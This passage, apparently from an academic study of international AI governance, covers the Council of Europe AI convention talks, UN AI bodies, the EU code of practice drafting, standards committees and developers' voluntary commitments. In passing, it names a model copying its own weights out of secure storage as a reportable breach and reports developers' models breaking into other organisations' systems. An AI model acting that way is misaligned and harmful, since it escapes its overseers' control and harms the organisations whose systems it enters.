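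Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence*, which relays the Euractiv report, says the committee took no formal decision on the American proposal. The secretariat nevertheless recorded the proposal in the minutes as if the committee had decided on it. Anonymous sources told Euractiv that Washington had pressed the secretariat, which wanted the United States to sign. The exclusion of groups from the drafting is not in doubt, since AlgorithmWatch was one of those kept out. Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) argued that closed drafting violated the committee's own terms of reference.

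Privacy can help negotiators make concessions that would embarrass them at home. In this case, it also made it harder for groups that wanted companies covered to find out which governments did not want this.

#### The dispute over companies

The treaty's zero draft applied to both public and private actors. By June 2023 the United States was proposing that the treaty cover only public bodies and let each government decide whether to include its companies, according to Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* (2023). The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU's members, wanted companies covered by default and offered an opt-out to satisfy the United States, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*.

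Both proposals let a government decide whether the treaty applied to its companies, so in theory they could have led to the same coverage. But under the American opt-in, companies would have stayed outside the treaty if their government did nothing, whereas the opt-out would have required the government to exempt them openly and defend the decision.

Talks in January 2024 ended in stalemate. The United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan threatened not to sign because of the dispute, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). Of the five, only Britain, a member state, could also vote.

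The final text, which ministers adopted on 17 May 2024, falls between the two proposals. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each party must also address the risks of other companies' AI activities, and must declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) points out that neither the convention nor its official commentary explains what those measures could be. The clause is stronger than the American opt-in, because a party cannot ignore companies altogether, but weaker than the Commission's opt-out, because a party can choose lighter measures without asking for an exemption.

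Companies were not the only subject on which the text changed or governments disagreed:

| Subject | Drafts and proposals in 2023 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Covered like public bodies; the US then proposed an opt-in | Each party chooses between the convention's obligations and "other appropriate measures" |
| Defence and national security | Defence excluded; governments discussed a wider exemption for national security | Defence excluded; parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security |
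| Data protection and non-discrimination | Some governments wanted general principles in place of rights | Both appear in a chapter of principles |
| Follow-up | Dispute over how strong it should be and whether to involve outside experts | A conference of the parties, which cannot impose penalties |

On the first three subjects, the adopted text moved towards the position of the governments that wanted more discretion. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the convention did not cover public and private actors equally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain*.

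#### Signatures without ratifications

The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. It had 21 signatories by June 2026, when Albania signed (Council of Europe, 2026). Signing shows support and obliges a government not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but only ratification binds it fully. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In late October the EU was still the only party to have ratified, according to the Dutch government's treaty record (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

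The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, and none of its 27 countries has signed separately. The three would most likely come from the 15 member states that have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

Slow ratification may reflect slow parliaments. North Macedonia, which signed in May 2026, still planned to analyse how the convention fitted its own law, and its justice minister welcomed the text's flexibility, according to the local news site Meta.mk. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) suggests another reason for caution: entry into force would start the conference of the parties, where governments could develop shared expectations about what the convention requires. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio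 describes, calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but for now governments mainly use it to show where they stand.

Three signatories have filed declarations. Norway will apply the convention's obligations to private companies, and Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The EU will apply the obligations to private companies through its AI Act, which already binds companies that sell or use AI in Europe. The EU therefore gave up little protection for its own residents when it accepted the compromise. The loss falls mainly on people in countries without such a law.

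The negotiation supports the realist view that a powerful state can shape a text without a vote. But European members kept some obligation to address private companies, which Washington had tried to make optional. They made concessions to win an American signature that may never lead to ratification. If the United States stays out, they will have weakened the treaty without getting the coverage they wanted. In *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, Javadi takes the leeway on national security and private companies as a sign that UN efforts may not produce a binding treaty.

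### The United Nations panel and dialogue

Both leading powers, the United States and China, supported the General Assembly's early work on AI. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which called for safe and trustworthy systems. In July China sponsored another, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. The Assembly adopted both without a vote. In September 2024 governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN text, to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI.

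A resolution of August 2025, again adopted without a vote, set the terms for two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to exchange views. Neither body can adopt binding rules, and both mandates exclude military uses.

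By the time the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States had turned against the panel. The Assembly approved the appointments despite American opposition, by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay also voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. About 70 states did not vote, so support was less broad than the margin suggests. The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in 2027.

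The panel could go ahead without American consent because scientists do not need it to assess published evidence about a model. They can inspect an unreleased model only if its developer lets them, and the Assembly has no power to make an American company do that.

### Organisations led by China and the United States

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, and the number later rose to 38, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru. Russia was among the first signatories, and China keeps the official text. Klerk.ru reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement, so the date may apply only to Russia.

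WAICO is meant to help members share technology, coordinate national strategies, run joint research and bring AI into industry and medicine. It describes the UN as the central platform for its work, and nothing in its stated purpose conflicts with the UN's, so it is a doubtful example of what Morse and Keohane call competitive regime creation. It could become one if its members used it to agree common positions, or if China offered technology on terms that drew governments away from UN programmes. WAICO is also one of several channels through which Russia promotes its approach to AI, along with the UN dialogue, the BRICS group of large emerging economies and other regional bodies.

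The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs among partner countries. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain were among the first to sign, and India joined in February 2026. Members sign a political declaration that creates no treaty obligations.

Pax Silica fits Benvenisti and Downs's description quite well. It is narrow, its membership is selective, and it has no independent officials who could turn against its founder. WAICO fits less well, since China has chosen a formal organisation with a treaty and open talk of the UN. Both offer members access to technology or supplies and set no limits on frontier models, so governments can join either without accepting a safety rule.

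### Middle powers as brokers

When the leading powers favour different forums, a country that both of them need can try to connect the two sides. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) calls such countries "technological swing states" and studies South Korea, Singapore and India. Tran argues that they gain influence because AI models are hard to understand. Even developers cannot fully explain a large model's behaviour, so governments rely on audits, certificates and documented procedures, much as drug regulators rely on clinical trials when a medicine's mechanism is not fully known. If the United States and China cannot check each other's claims, a third country that both trust may be able to certify them.

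South Korea's strategy was to delay and hedge. It makes more than 60 per cent of the world's memory chips, and in 2024 it sold over half of its chip exports to China, while depending on the United States for its security. After Washington restricted chip exports to China in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories with American equipment. The waivers gave the companies time, but in mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might withdraw them. The episode shows that South Korea could bargain over access to equipment, but it is weak evidence of whether Seoul could bring Washington and Beijing closer on safety.

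Singapore cooperates with each side on selected subjects. It published a framework for AI governance in 2019 and has since tried to make its rules compatible with OECD principles, ISO technical standards and South-East Asian data rules. A company that meets Singapore's requirements may find it easier to comply elsewhere. This approach can spread a standard without a treaty, though it works best where governments already want similar things.

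India tries to influence how governments define the problem. Tran credits it with moving the G20's discussion of AI in 2023 towards development and inclusion, and expected the New Delhi summit to continue this work. At that summit, India found wording that the United States and China would both sign despite their rivalry, but the declaration was undemanding, so their signatures don't show that India narrowed their differences over safety rules.

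Tran acknowledges that the three cases are a selective sample and does not claim that the countries planned these strategies in advance. All three have joined Pax Silica, which makes it harder for Beijing to accept them as neutral certifiers. A fairer test of brokerage would be a case in which Washington or Beijing refused to discuss a safety rule directly and then accepted it through one of these countries.

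### Avoiding constraint, or going ahead without the strong

Strong states gain from a choice of forums, but in AI they have seldom needed one to escape a rule. The UN panel has no authority over the United States, so the United States did not have to build a rival to avoid UN authority. It got a weaker text in Strasbourg by staying in the negotiations, and then did not ratify it. Its bargaining power came from how well it could do without an agreement, as in the earlier example, and fragmentation added little. Benvenisti and Downs's argument applies better to trade, where strong states wanted rules that would bind others and had to find a body that would adopt them.

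Other governments have set up a scientific panel, held a worldwide dialogue and written a treaty in forums where neither the CCW's consensus rule nor a reluctant summit host could stop them. Institutionalists can fairly count these as progress, since repeated meetings and shared evidence may change what governments want. But none of the three yet requires a frontier developer to test a model or delay its release if its own government objects.

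The Kadi case suggests that, to go further, a forum would need leverage over the actor it wants to constrain. European judges changed the Security Council's procedure because the Council could not apply its sanctions in Europe without them. Among the parties that negotiated the AI convention, the EU comes closest to having such leverage over American developers, but that leverage comes from the AI Act and the size of the European market, which the EU would have without any treaty.

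## How developers negotiate the standards that bind them

The EU's AI Act binds developers that no treaty yet covers, but it describes their duties in general terms. Companies with the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but the Act does not specify which tests they must run. Independent experts filled in the details in a code of practice and negotiated much of it with the companies that would have to follow it.

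### Why governments bargain with developers

AI developers have no vote at a treaty conference and cannot veto an EU law, but they know how they train and test their models, and nobody else can examine an unreleased model without their consent. Regulators also struggle to hire people who could check what companies tell them. When the EU published its code in July 2025, the experts who had drafted the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. In their statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited Britain's AI Security Institute as an example to follow because it had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying far more than governments usually do.

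Developers can also refuse to sign a voluntary text, or keep a product out of a market whose rules they dislike. In 2024 Meta withheld multimodal models from the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. A threat to withhold products is less credible from a company that earns much of its revenue in Europe.

Drafters can sometimes answer a technical objection without inside knowledge. One draft of the EU code required companies to estimate, before training a model, how much computing power they would use. When some objected to the extra work, the drafters replied that training was so expensive that companies were unlikely to begin without an estimate, and kept the requirement. It is much harder for outsiders to judge a claim that a particular safety test would not work.

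### Who drafted the EU code

The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, one of three, applies to models with systemic risk. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The Code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the chapter, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

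Three working groups wrote the chapter. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna, chaired the group on risk assessment. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on companies' internal governance. The Commission's AI Office chose the chairs and their deputies partly for their independence, and none of them could have financial interests in the industry.

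Nearly 1,000 participants from industry, universities and civil society could comment on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) reports that an opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336. The chairs also held workshops for the developers alone.

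Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" (Euronews, 2025). *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports the groups' later complaint to the European Ombudsman that consultancies hired by the Commission to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. The American government also sent a letter opposing the code through its mission in Brussels.

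Complaints about access grew as the text neared completion. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that, after publication, members of the European Parliament protested that most developers had reportedly seen the full final draft while Parliament had not been consulted.

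Developers had more contact with the drafters than most participants did, partly because they could explain which measures were feasible. The drafts are better evidence of what developers gained than the amount of contact is.

### What changed between the drafts

The second draft appeared in December 2024 and the final text in July 2025. Some provisions became weaker between the two, and others became stricter.

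| Subject | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Five, including large-scale illegal discrimination | Four, without discrimination |
| Safety commitments | 19 | 10 |
| Performance indicators | Yes, some with numerical targets | None |
| Outside evaluation before release | Required if the company cannot show that the model adds no risk, or lacks the expertise to assess it | Required unless the model is similar to one already judged safe, or the company finds no qualified evaluator |
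| First report of a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Keeping incident records | At least 12 months | At least five years |

The drafters merged several commitments, so the fall in their number is a poor measure of their strength. Dropping the indicators did weaken verification. One of them would have measured whether outside researchers got access to a released model within 30 days of asking.

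#### The list of risks

DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* lists six types of systemic risk in the first draft: cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The second draft treated automated research as part of loss of control. In the third, the drafters moved discrimination to a list of optional risks that also included privacy.

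*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group CDT, attributes the change to a narrow reading of the Act, in which a risk counts as systemic only if the most advanced capabilities cause it. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act objected that assessing several risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary".

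The Act gives the narrow reading some support, since it ties systemic risk to advanced capabilities and even a simple model can discriminate. But its preamble lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risks. As a partial compromise, the final text requires companies to draw on a longer list, which includes discrimination and privacy, when they look for further risks, but lets them decide whether any of these is systemic for their model.

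#### Outside evaluation

Companies feared that compulsory outside assessment would become a system of prior approval, and they doubted that there were enough qualified assessors. Other participants wanted stricter testing before release. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) describes both positions and, as a compromise, limits the assessment requirement to certain cases.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, noted that the third draft would make it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment. It still considered that draft weaker than the first overall. Trade associations continued their opposition. A representative of DOT Europe, which speaks for internet companies, complained to Euronews (2025) that the AI Act itself did not require third-party assessment, and EuroISPA (2025) published a joint industry statement in May with the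 same objection.

The developers did not get their way. The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies to have independent evaluators test a model unless one of two exemptions applies. The first covers a model that resembles an existing safe model and scores no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that add no real risk, so a company could seldom use it for its most powerful new model. The second covers a company that searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and finds no qualified evaluator. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption could matter a good deal because the field has few evaluators.

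The companies most feared having to get approval before releasing a model, and the drafters reassured them on this point. A developer must give the AI Office its risk report by the time it puts the model on the market, though it can sometimes deliver the full version up to 15 working days later. The company decides whether to release the model, so a poor result from an outside evaluator does not automatically block the release.

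#### Incident reports

The final deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days to report its model's part in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A model copying its own weights out of secure storage counts as a security breach. The company must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

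Industry got most of what it wanted on near misses, in which a serious incident almost happened. It wanted companies to report only confirmed incidents. The final text requires companies to report data on near misses only when they are probably connected to a serious incident that did occur. Regulators may therefore miss warnings that come before the first accident.

#### How much lobbying achieved

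*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, allows a rough comparison of what industry asked for with what it got. The paper argued for making outside assessment optional and for removing manipulation from the list of required risks, but the drafters did neither. The paper also opposed a separate assessment of each model's risks and safety plans soon after the company had notified the AI Office, and the final text does not include one. It asked for an end to near-miss reporting, which the final text narrows but does not remove.

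Industry had more success in reducing paperwork than in avoiding outside scrutiny. Lobbying may not have produced the changes, because the drafters also wanted a simpler text. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Much of what industry disliked survived, which counts against the strongest claims that companies wrote their own rules.

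Reactions to the final text were mixed. BSA (2025), a software trade group, welcomed its flexibility and better protection of trade secrets. The law firm Paul, Weiss's memo *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* observed that the drafters had reduced the detail on risk assessment and relied more on general principles. General wording lets companies adopt better methods as the science improves, but it makes a breach harder for regulators to prove.

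### How the law gives the code force

Meta, Google and OpenAI held off signing the code immediately after it was published, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. Google and OpenAI later signed. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, having objected to the copyright rules in particular. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer is on the list.

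The Act still binds companies that refuse the code. Its duties on systemic risk apply to every developer that offers a model posing such risk in the EU, so xAI and Meta have to show by other means that they meet the duties covered by the parts they did not sign. Signing gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, though not conclusive proof of it. According to the timetable in IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office can enforce these duties from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for older ones. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

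Suppose following the code costs a company 3 units. If it refuses, it must find its own way to comply with the law, at a cost of 2, and faces a one-in-four risk of a dispute with the regulator that would cost 12. Refusing then costs 2 + (0.25 × 12) = 5 on average, so the company signs. With no law behind the code, refusing would cost nothing, and the company would sign only if signing earned it goodwill worth at least 3 units.

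However, the threat of enforcement has to be believable. If the company puts the chance of a dispute at one in twenty, refusing costs only 2.6 and is the better choice. The extra AI Office staff that the drafters requested would therefore affect how much companies want to sign, as well as how closely they are monitored afterwards.

Binding law also changes what companies lobby for. Rejecting the code does not free them from the duties, so they have reason to influence how experts interpret those duties, and large companies can afford to keep doing so. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of corporate power, puts EU lobbying spending by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than €35 million in 2025. That figure covers all digital policy, and the code accounted for only a small part of it.

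### Technical standards committees

Technical standards can fill in the details of a law in much the same way. The EU code's drafters described it as a possible bridge until a European standard for general-purpose models exists.

SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC, writes international AI standards. Countries take part through their national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN or Britain's BSI. Each body runs a committee in which companies, researchers, officials and sometimes consumer groups agree on a national position.

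A standard starts as a proposal, which the members of the international committee must approve. A working group of experts nominated by the national bodies then writes a draft. Many of these experts are company employees, though formally they contribute their own expertise and do not represent a country. The national bodies comment on successive drafts, and the working group must address their comments. Finally, the national bodies vote, with one vote per country. Companies have no vote, but their staff can write the draft and also help decide how a national body votes.

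The best-known result so far is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It sets out how an organisation should manage AI, for instance by assigning responsibilities and reviewing risks. Auditors can certify that a company follows it. The standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so a company could meet it and still release a model that others consider unsafe.

Experts' employers usually pay for their time and travel, which favours large companies, but money does not fully explain influence. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argued that companies do better when their domestic institutions fit the international ones. ISO and IEC accept one national body per country. European countries mostly have a single, well-organised body, which informs companies early and presents a common position on their behalf. The United States has hundreds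 of competing standards organisations, so American companies often learned of proposals later and had less influence, despite their technical strength.

Büthe and Mattli tested this with surveys of companies in the United States and Europe. They also compared product standards with accounting standards and found the reverse pattern in accounting. American accounting had one dominant standard-setter while European accounting was more fragmented, and American interests had more influence on the international rules. This reversal is the most persuasive part of their evidence, because a general advantage for Europe or for the richest companies could not explain it.

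Applied to AI, the theory predicts that European countries and China, whose government closely coordinates its standards work, will have more influence in ISO and IEC than their share of frontier models suggests. It may be less accurate for the largest developers, because a company with offices in ten countries can place employees in several national committees and so does not depend on the American system to learn about a proposal.

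European standards have a stronger legal effect than international ones. The Commission can ask two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard for a law. If the Commission then publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a company following the standard complies with the legal duties it covers. National bodies supply the experts and vote, as in ISO, but larger countries' votes carry more weight.

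In 2023 the Commission requested standards on ten subjects for the AI Act, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC's joint AI committee missed its original deadline of April 2025. The first standard to reach public comment, on quality management, did so in October 2025. That month the two bodies agreed to skip some procedural steps, hoping to have the main standards ready by late 2026. Lawmakers have since postponed many of the duties that the standards support. Most of the standards concern AI in sensitive uses such as hiring or medicine, so they will not replace the code's rules for frontier models even when they are finished.

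*Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report from one of the campaign groups that criticised the code's drafting, identified 143 members of the European committee. Of these, 55 per cent worked for companies or consultancies and 9 per cent came from civil society. The figures show who could take part but not whose wording was adopted, and some of the companies had opposing interests. Analysing comments and drafts, as is possible for the EU code, would give stronger evidence, but standards committees do not normally publish them.

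### Promises without a law behind them

Most other safety standards that developers have accepted are promises to governments.

| Text | What companies promised | Legal force | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | To set risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below them | None | Companies publish their own safety frameworks |
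| G7 reporting framework, February 2025 | To describe how they apply the Hiroshima code | None | The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them |
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, February 2026 | To share aggregate data on how people use AI, and to improve testing across languages and cultures | None | No outside inspection |
| White House accord, September 2026 | To adopt internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | None | Outside auditors, but no common auditor or method |

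The Seoul text has the strongest content of the four because it is the only one in which companies promised not to build or release a model under some conditions. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides when a model has reached them. The New Delhi commitments could help governments study AI's effects on work and could improve models for speakers of neglected languages. They do little about severe risks from frontier models, which is consistent with the host's emphasis on development and access in the governments' declaration.

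The White House accord looks stronger than the Seoul commitments on verification because it provides for outsiders to look inside the company. How much they find will depend on whom the company hires and what it lets them see. Companies reporting under the G7 framework all answer the same questions, which makes their answers easier to compare, but a company can complete the report by accurately describing a weak practice.

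### Whether companies kept their promises

Jennifer Wang and colleagues measured compliance with an earlier set of promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Sixteen companies had made eight commitments to the Biden administration, on subjects such as testing and security. The researchers used a detailed scoring scheme to grade each company on public evidence that it had kept its promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it.

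These scores measure what companies disclose. A company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose it would get no points, and there are good reasons to keep some security details secret. The 11 companies may therefore have protected their models despite the low score, but the public could not tell whether they had, which is a serious weakness in a promise that nobody else verifies.

The companies that joined the Seoul commitments agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, and whether they did is the simplest test of the commitments. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 had published one, according to METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI had theirs before the Seoul summit, so the promise required little change from them, as Downs and colleagues would have expected. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in the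 days before the Paris deadline. That timing is good evidence that even a voluntary commitment can change what companies do if it has a deadline and an easily observed result.

The safety frameworks that developers have published leave much room for improvement. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues, assessed the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so companies could improve substantially without inventing anything new. The criteria are demanding, and critics could say that methods from aviation or nuclear power do not suit a technology whose failures are harder to predict. But most companies also failed to say at what point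 they would stop developing a model, which is close to the central promise they made in Seoul.

Vague wording makes it hard to establish a breach. Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published safety information about it only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, while Google maintained that it was fulfilling them. The commitments require transparency but set no deadline for publishing test results, so both sides could cite them. No court or other body had the authority to settle the dispute.

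### Developers who ask for rules

In 2026 some calls for tighter constraints came from the industry itself, including the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. On 9 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pressing for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace of development, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised to match that commitment.

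A company's leaders might ask for a law because they fear what advanced AI could do. They would suffer from a worldwide disaster like everyone else, and they may know more than outsiders about how close one is. But this fear does not explain why they would ask for a law instead of slowing down on their own.

Competition helps explain why developers want governments involved. A developer that delays a model alone bears the whole cost of the delay, while its rivals may release something just as dangerous. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Amodei's proposals fit this explanation. Anthropic could admit evaluators on its own at modest cost, but slowing down would require its rivals to do the same. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might also break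 competition law, which gives them another reason to want government involvement.

Reputation is harder to separate from either motive. The September appeals came after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems over the summer. Asking for regulation can reassure the public and places almost no burden on a company until lawmakers write a bill. A national law might also replace stricter or conflicting state laws. If reputation were the main motive, companies would support regulation in general and resist the duties that would change their plans. The trade associations' campaign against outside evaluation in Europe somewhat fits this pattern. But an association's position can hide disagreement among its members, and Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the code that resulted.

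Rules can also protect established companies from newcomers, as Kratsios argued. A rule as narrow as the EU code's safety chapter would spare small companies, but it could still hurt a well-funded newcomer trying to catch up or a developer that gives its models away and earns little from them.

Companies' positions on the details of a bill would distinguish these motives better than the appeals do. A company worried mainly about its rivals should accept expensive duties as long as they bind every frontier developer and someone checks compliance. A company that wanted protection from newcomers would resist exemptions for small developers, and a company concerned with its image would prefer duties it already meets.

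## Market access and domestic politics

A government with a large market can impose a strict rule on foreign companies without a treaty by making the rule a condition of selling to its residents. If companies find it cheaper to follow the rule everywhere than to run two versions of a product, people in other countries get the same protection even though their governments never agreed to the rule. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels Effect because the EU is its main source.

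Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, distinguishes two forms of the Brussels effect. In the de facto form, companies follow EU rules worldwide. In the de jure form, foreign governments adopt similar laws, sometimes because local companies that already comply with the EU's rules ask them to. Bradford does not consider this coercion, since companies are responding to market incentives. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) agrees with critics who call market-access conditions coercive because they subject people abroad to rules they had no say in making.

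### Bradford's conditions applied to frontier AI

For the effect to occur, a jurisdiction needs a large and fairly uniform consumer market, regulators able to enforce its rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rule must also apply to something that cannot easily move elsewhere, and companies must find it impractical or unprofitable to treat that market separately.

Europe's market is large enough to give it potential influence over AI rules abroad, but enforcement is a weaker point. Europe is the world's largest importer of digital services, according to the Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets*. *Even Giants* (2022) argues that a jurisdiction can use the power its market size gives it only if it can write, monitor and enforce its own rules. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act, according to Chatham House,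 but the experts who drafted its code of practice thought the AI Office badly short of safety staff. The EU had the political will to use its power in 2024, but that will has weakened since.

The AI Act applies to any model offered in the EU, wherever it was trained, so a developer cannot avoid the law by moving its data centres. Bradford thinks consumer rules spread better than financial ones because customers cannot move as easily as investment can. But a developer can train a model in the United States and use it there for its own research, largely outside the Act's reach, until it offers the model in Europe.

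Whether a developer can treat Europe separately depends on what the rule requires. Training a second frontier model for Europe would be very expensive, so measures that apply to the model itself, such as protecting its weights from theft, tend to benefit people outside Europe too. Filters and features are easier to vary by country. When Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, OpenAI got it restored partly by adding an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. A developer can also delay or withhold a release in Europe, as Meta did with its multimodal models.

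Suppose a developer earns 20 units a year in Europe. Complying with a European rule costs 3, and keeping a separate European version costs another 4. Applying the rule elsewhere costs little if the rule only requires a risk report, but a lot if it requires a six-month wait before release.

| European rule | Cost of following it everywhere | Cost of a separate European version | Cost of leaving Europe | Cheapest choice |
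|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report (1 to extend elsewhere) | 4 | 7 | 20 | Follow it everywhere |
| Six-month wait (30 to extend elsewhere) | 33 | 7 | 20 | Separate version |
| Rule that costs 25 in Europe alone (1 to extend elsewhere) | 26 | 29 | 20 | Leave |

The EU could try to prevent separate treatment by admitting only models whose developers had observed the waiting period worldwide. Complying would then cost the developer 33, while access to the EU market is worth only 20, so it would leave. Developers will not accept rules that cost them more than market access is worth, and rules spread most easily when they cost little to follow elsewhere. The rules that strong actors object to most, those that would slow them down, are the hardest to spread in this way.

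### Drezner's objection

In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that agreement among the great powers is both necessary and sufficient for effective global regulation. He defined great powers by the size and variety of their internal markets, which at the time meant the United States and the EU. Together they secured the intellectual property rules of the Uruguay Round. Where they disagreed, as on genetically modified crops, each kept its own standard. Governments sometimes adopt what Drezner called "sham standards", texts too vague to enforce, and he gave the regulation of internet content as an example.

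According to Cato Unbound's *How Global Should Government Be*, negotiations fail when adjusting to a common standard would cost a large economy too much. Drezner traced those costs to domestic industries. Companies that can move abroad may do so, but farmers and others with fixed assets cannot, so they pressure their government instead.

When large markets disagree, Bradford expects the stricter regulator to prevail if her conditions hold, while Drezner expects rival or sham standards. Genetically modified crops do not show which of them is right, because farmers can grow different crops for different markets, so Bradford would not expect convergence either. A better test would be a product that companies cannot make in separate versions for each market.

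AI offers some support for Drezner's model, since the undemanding New Delhi declaration comes close to what he calls a sham standard. Agreement has also become harder to reach since he wrote. A column in The Washington Post pointed out that American output had fallen from more than a third of the world total in the mid-1980s to closer to a fifth, and that two great markets no longer dominated the world economy. China now has to be part of any agreement. But market size is a poorer measure of power in AI than in consumer goods, because Europe is a huge customer with few frontier developers or chip factories of its own. Jonathan Bach's review of *All Politics Is Global* also cautions that Drezner's model rests on a few cases, all still developing when he wrote.

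### What has spread from Europe

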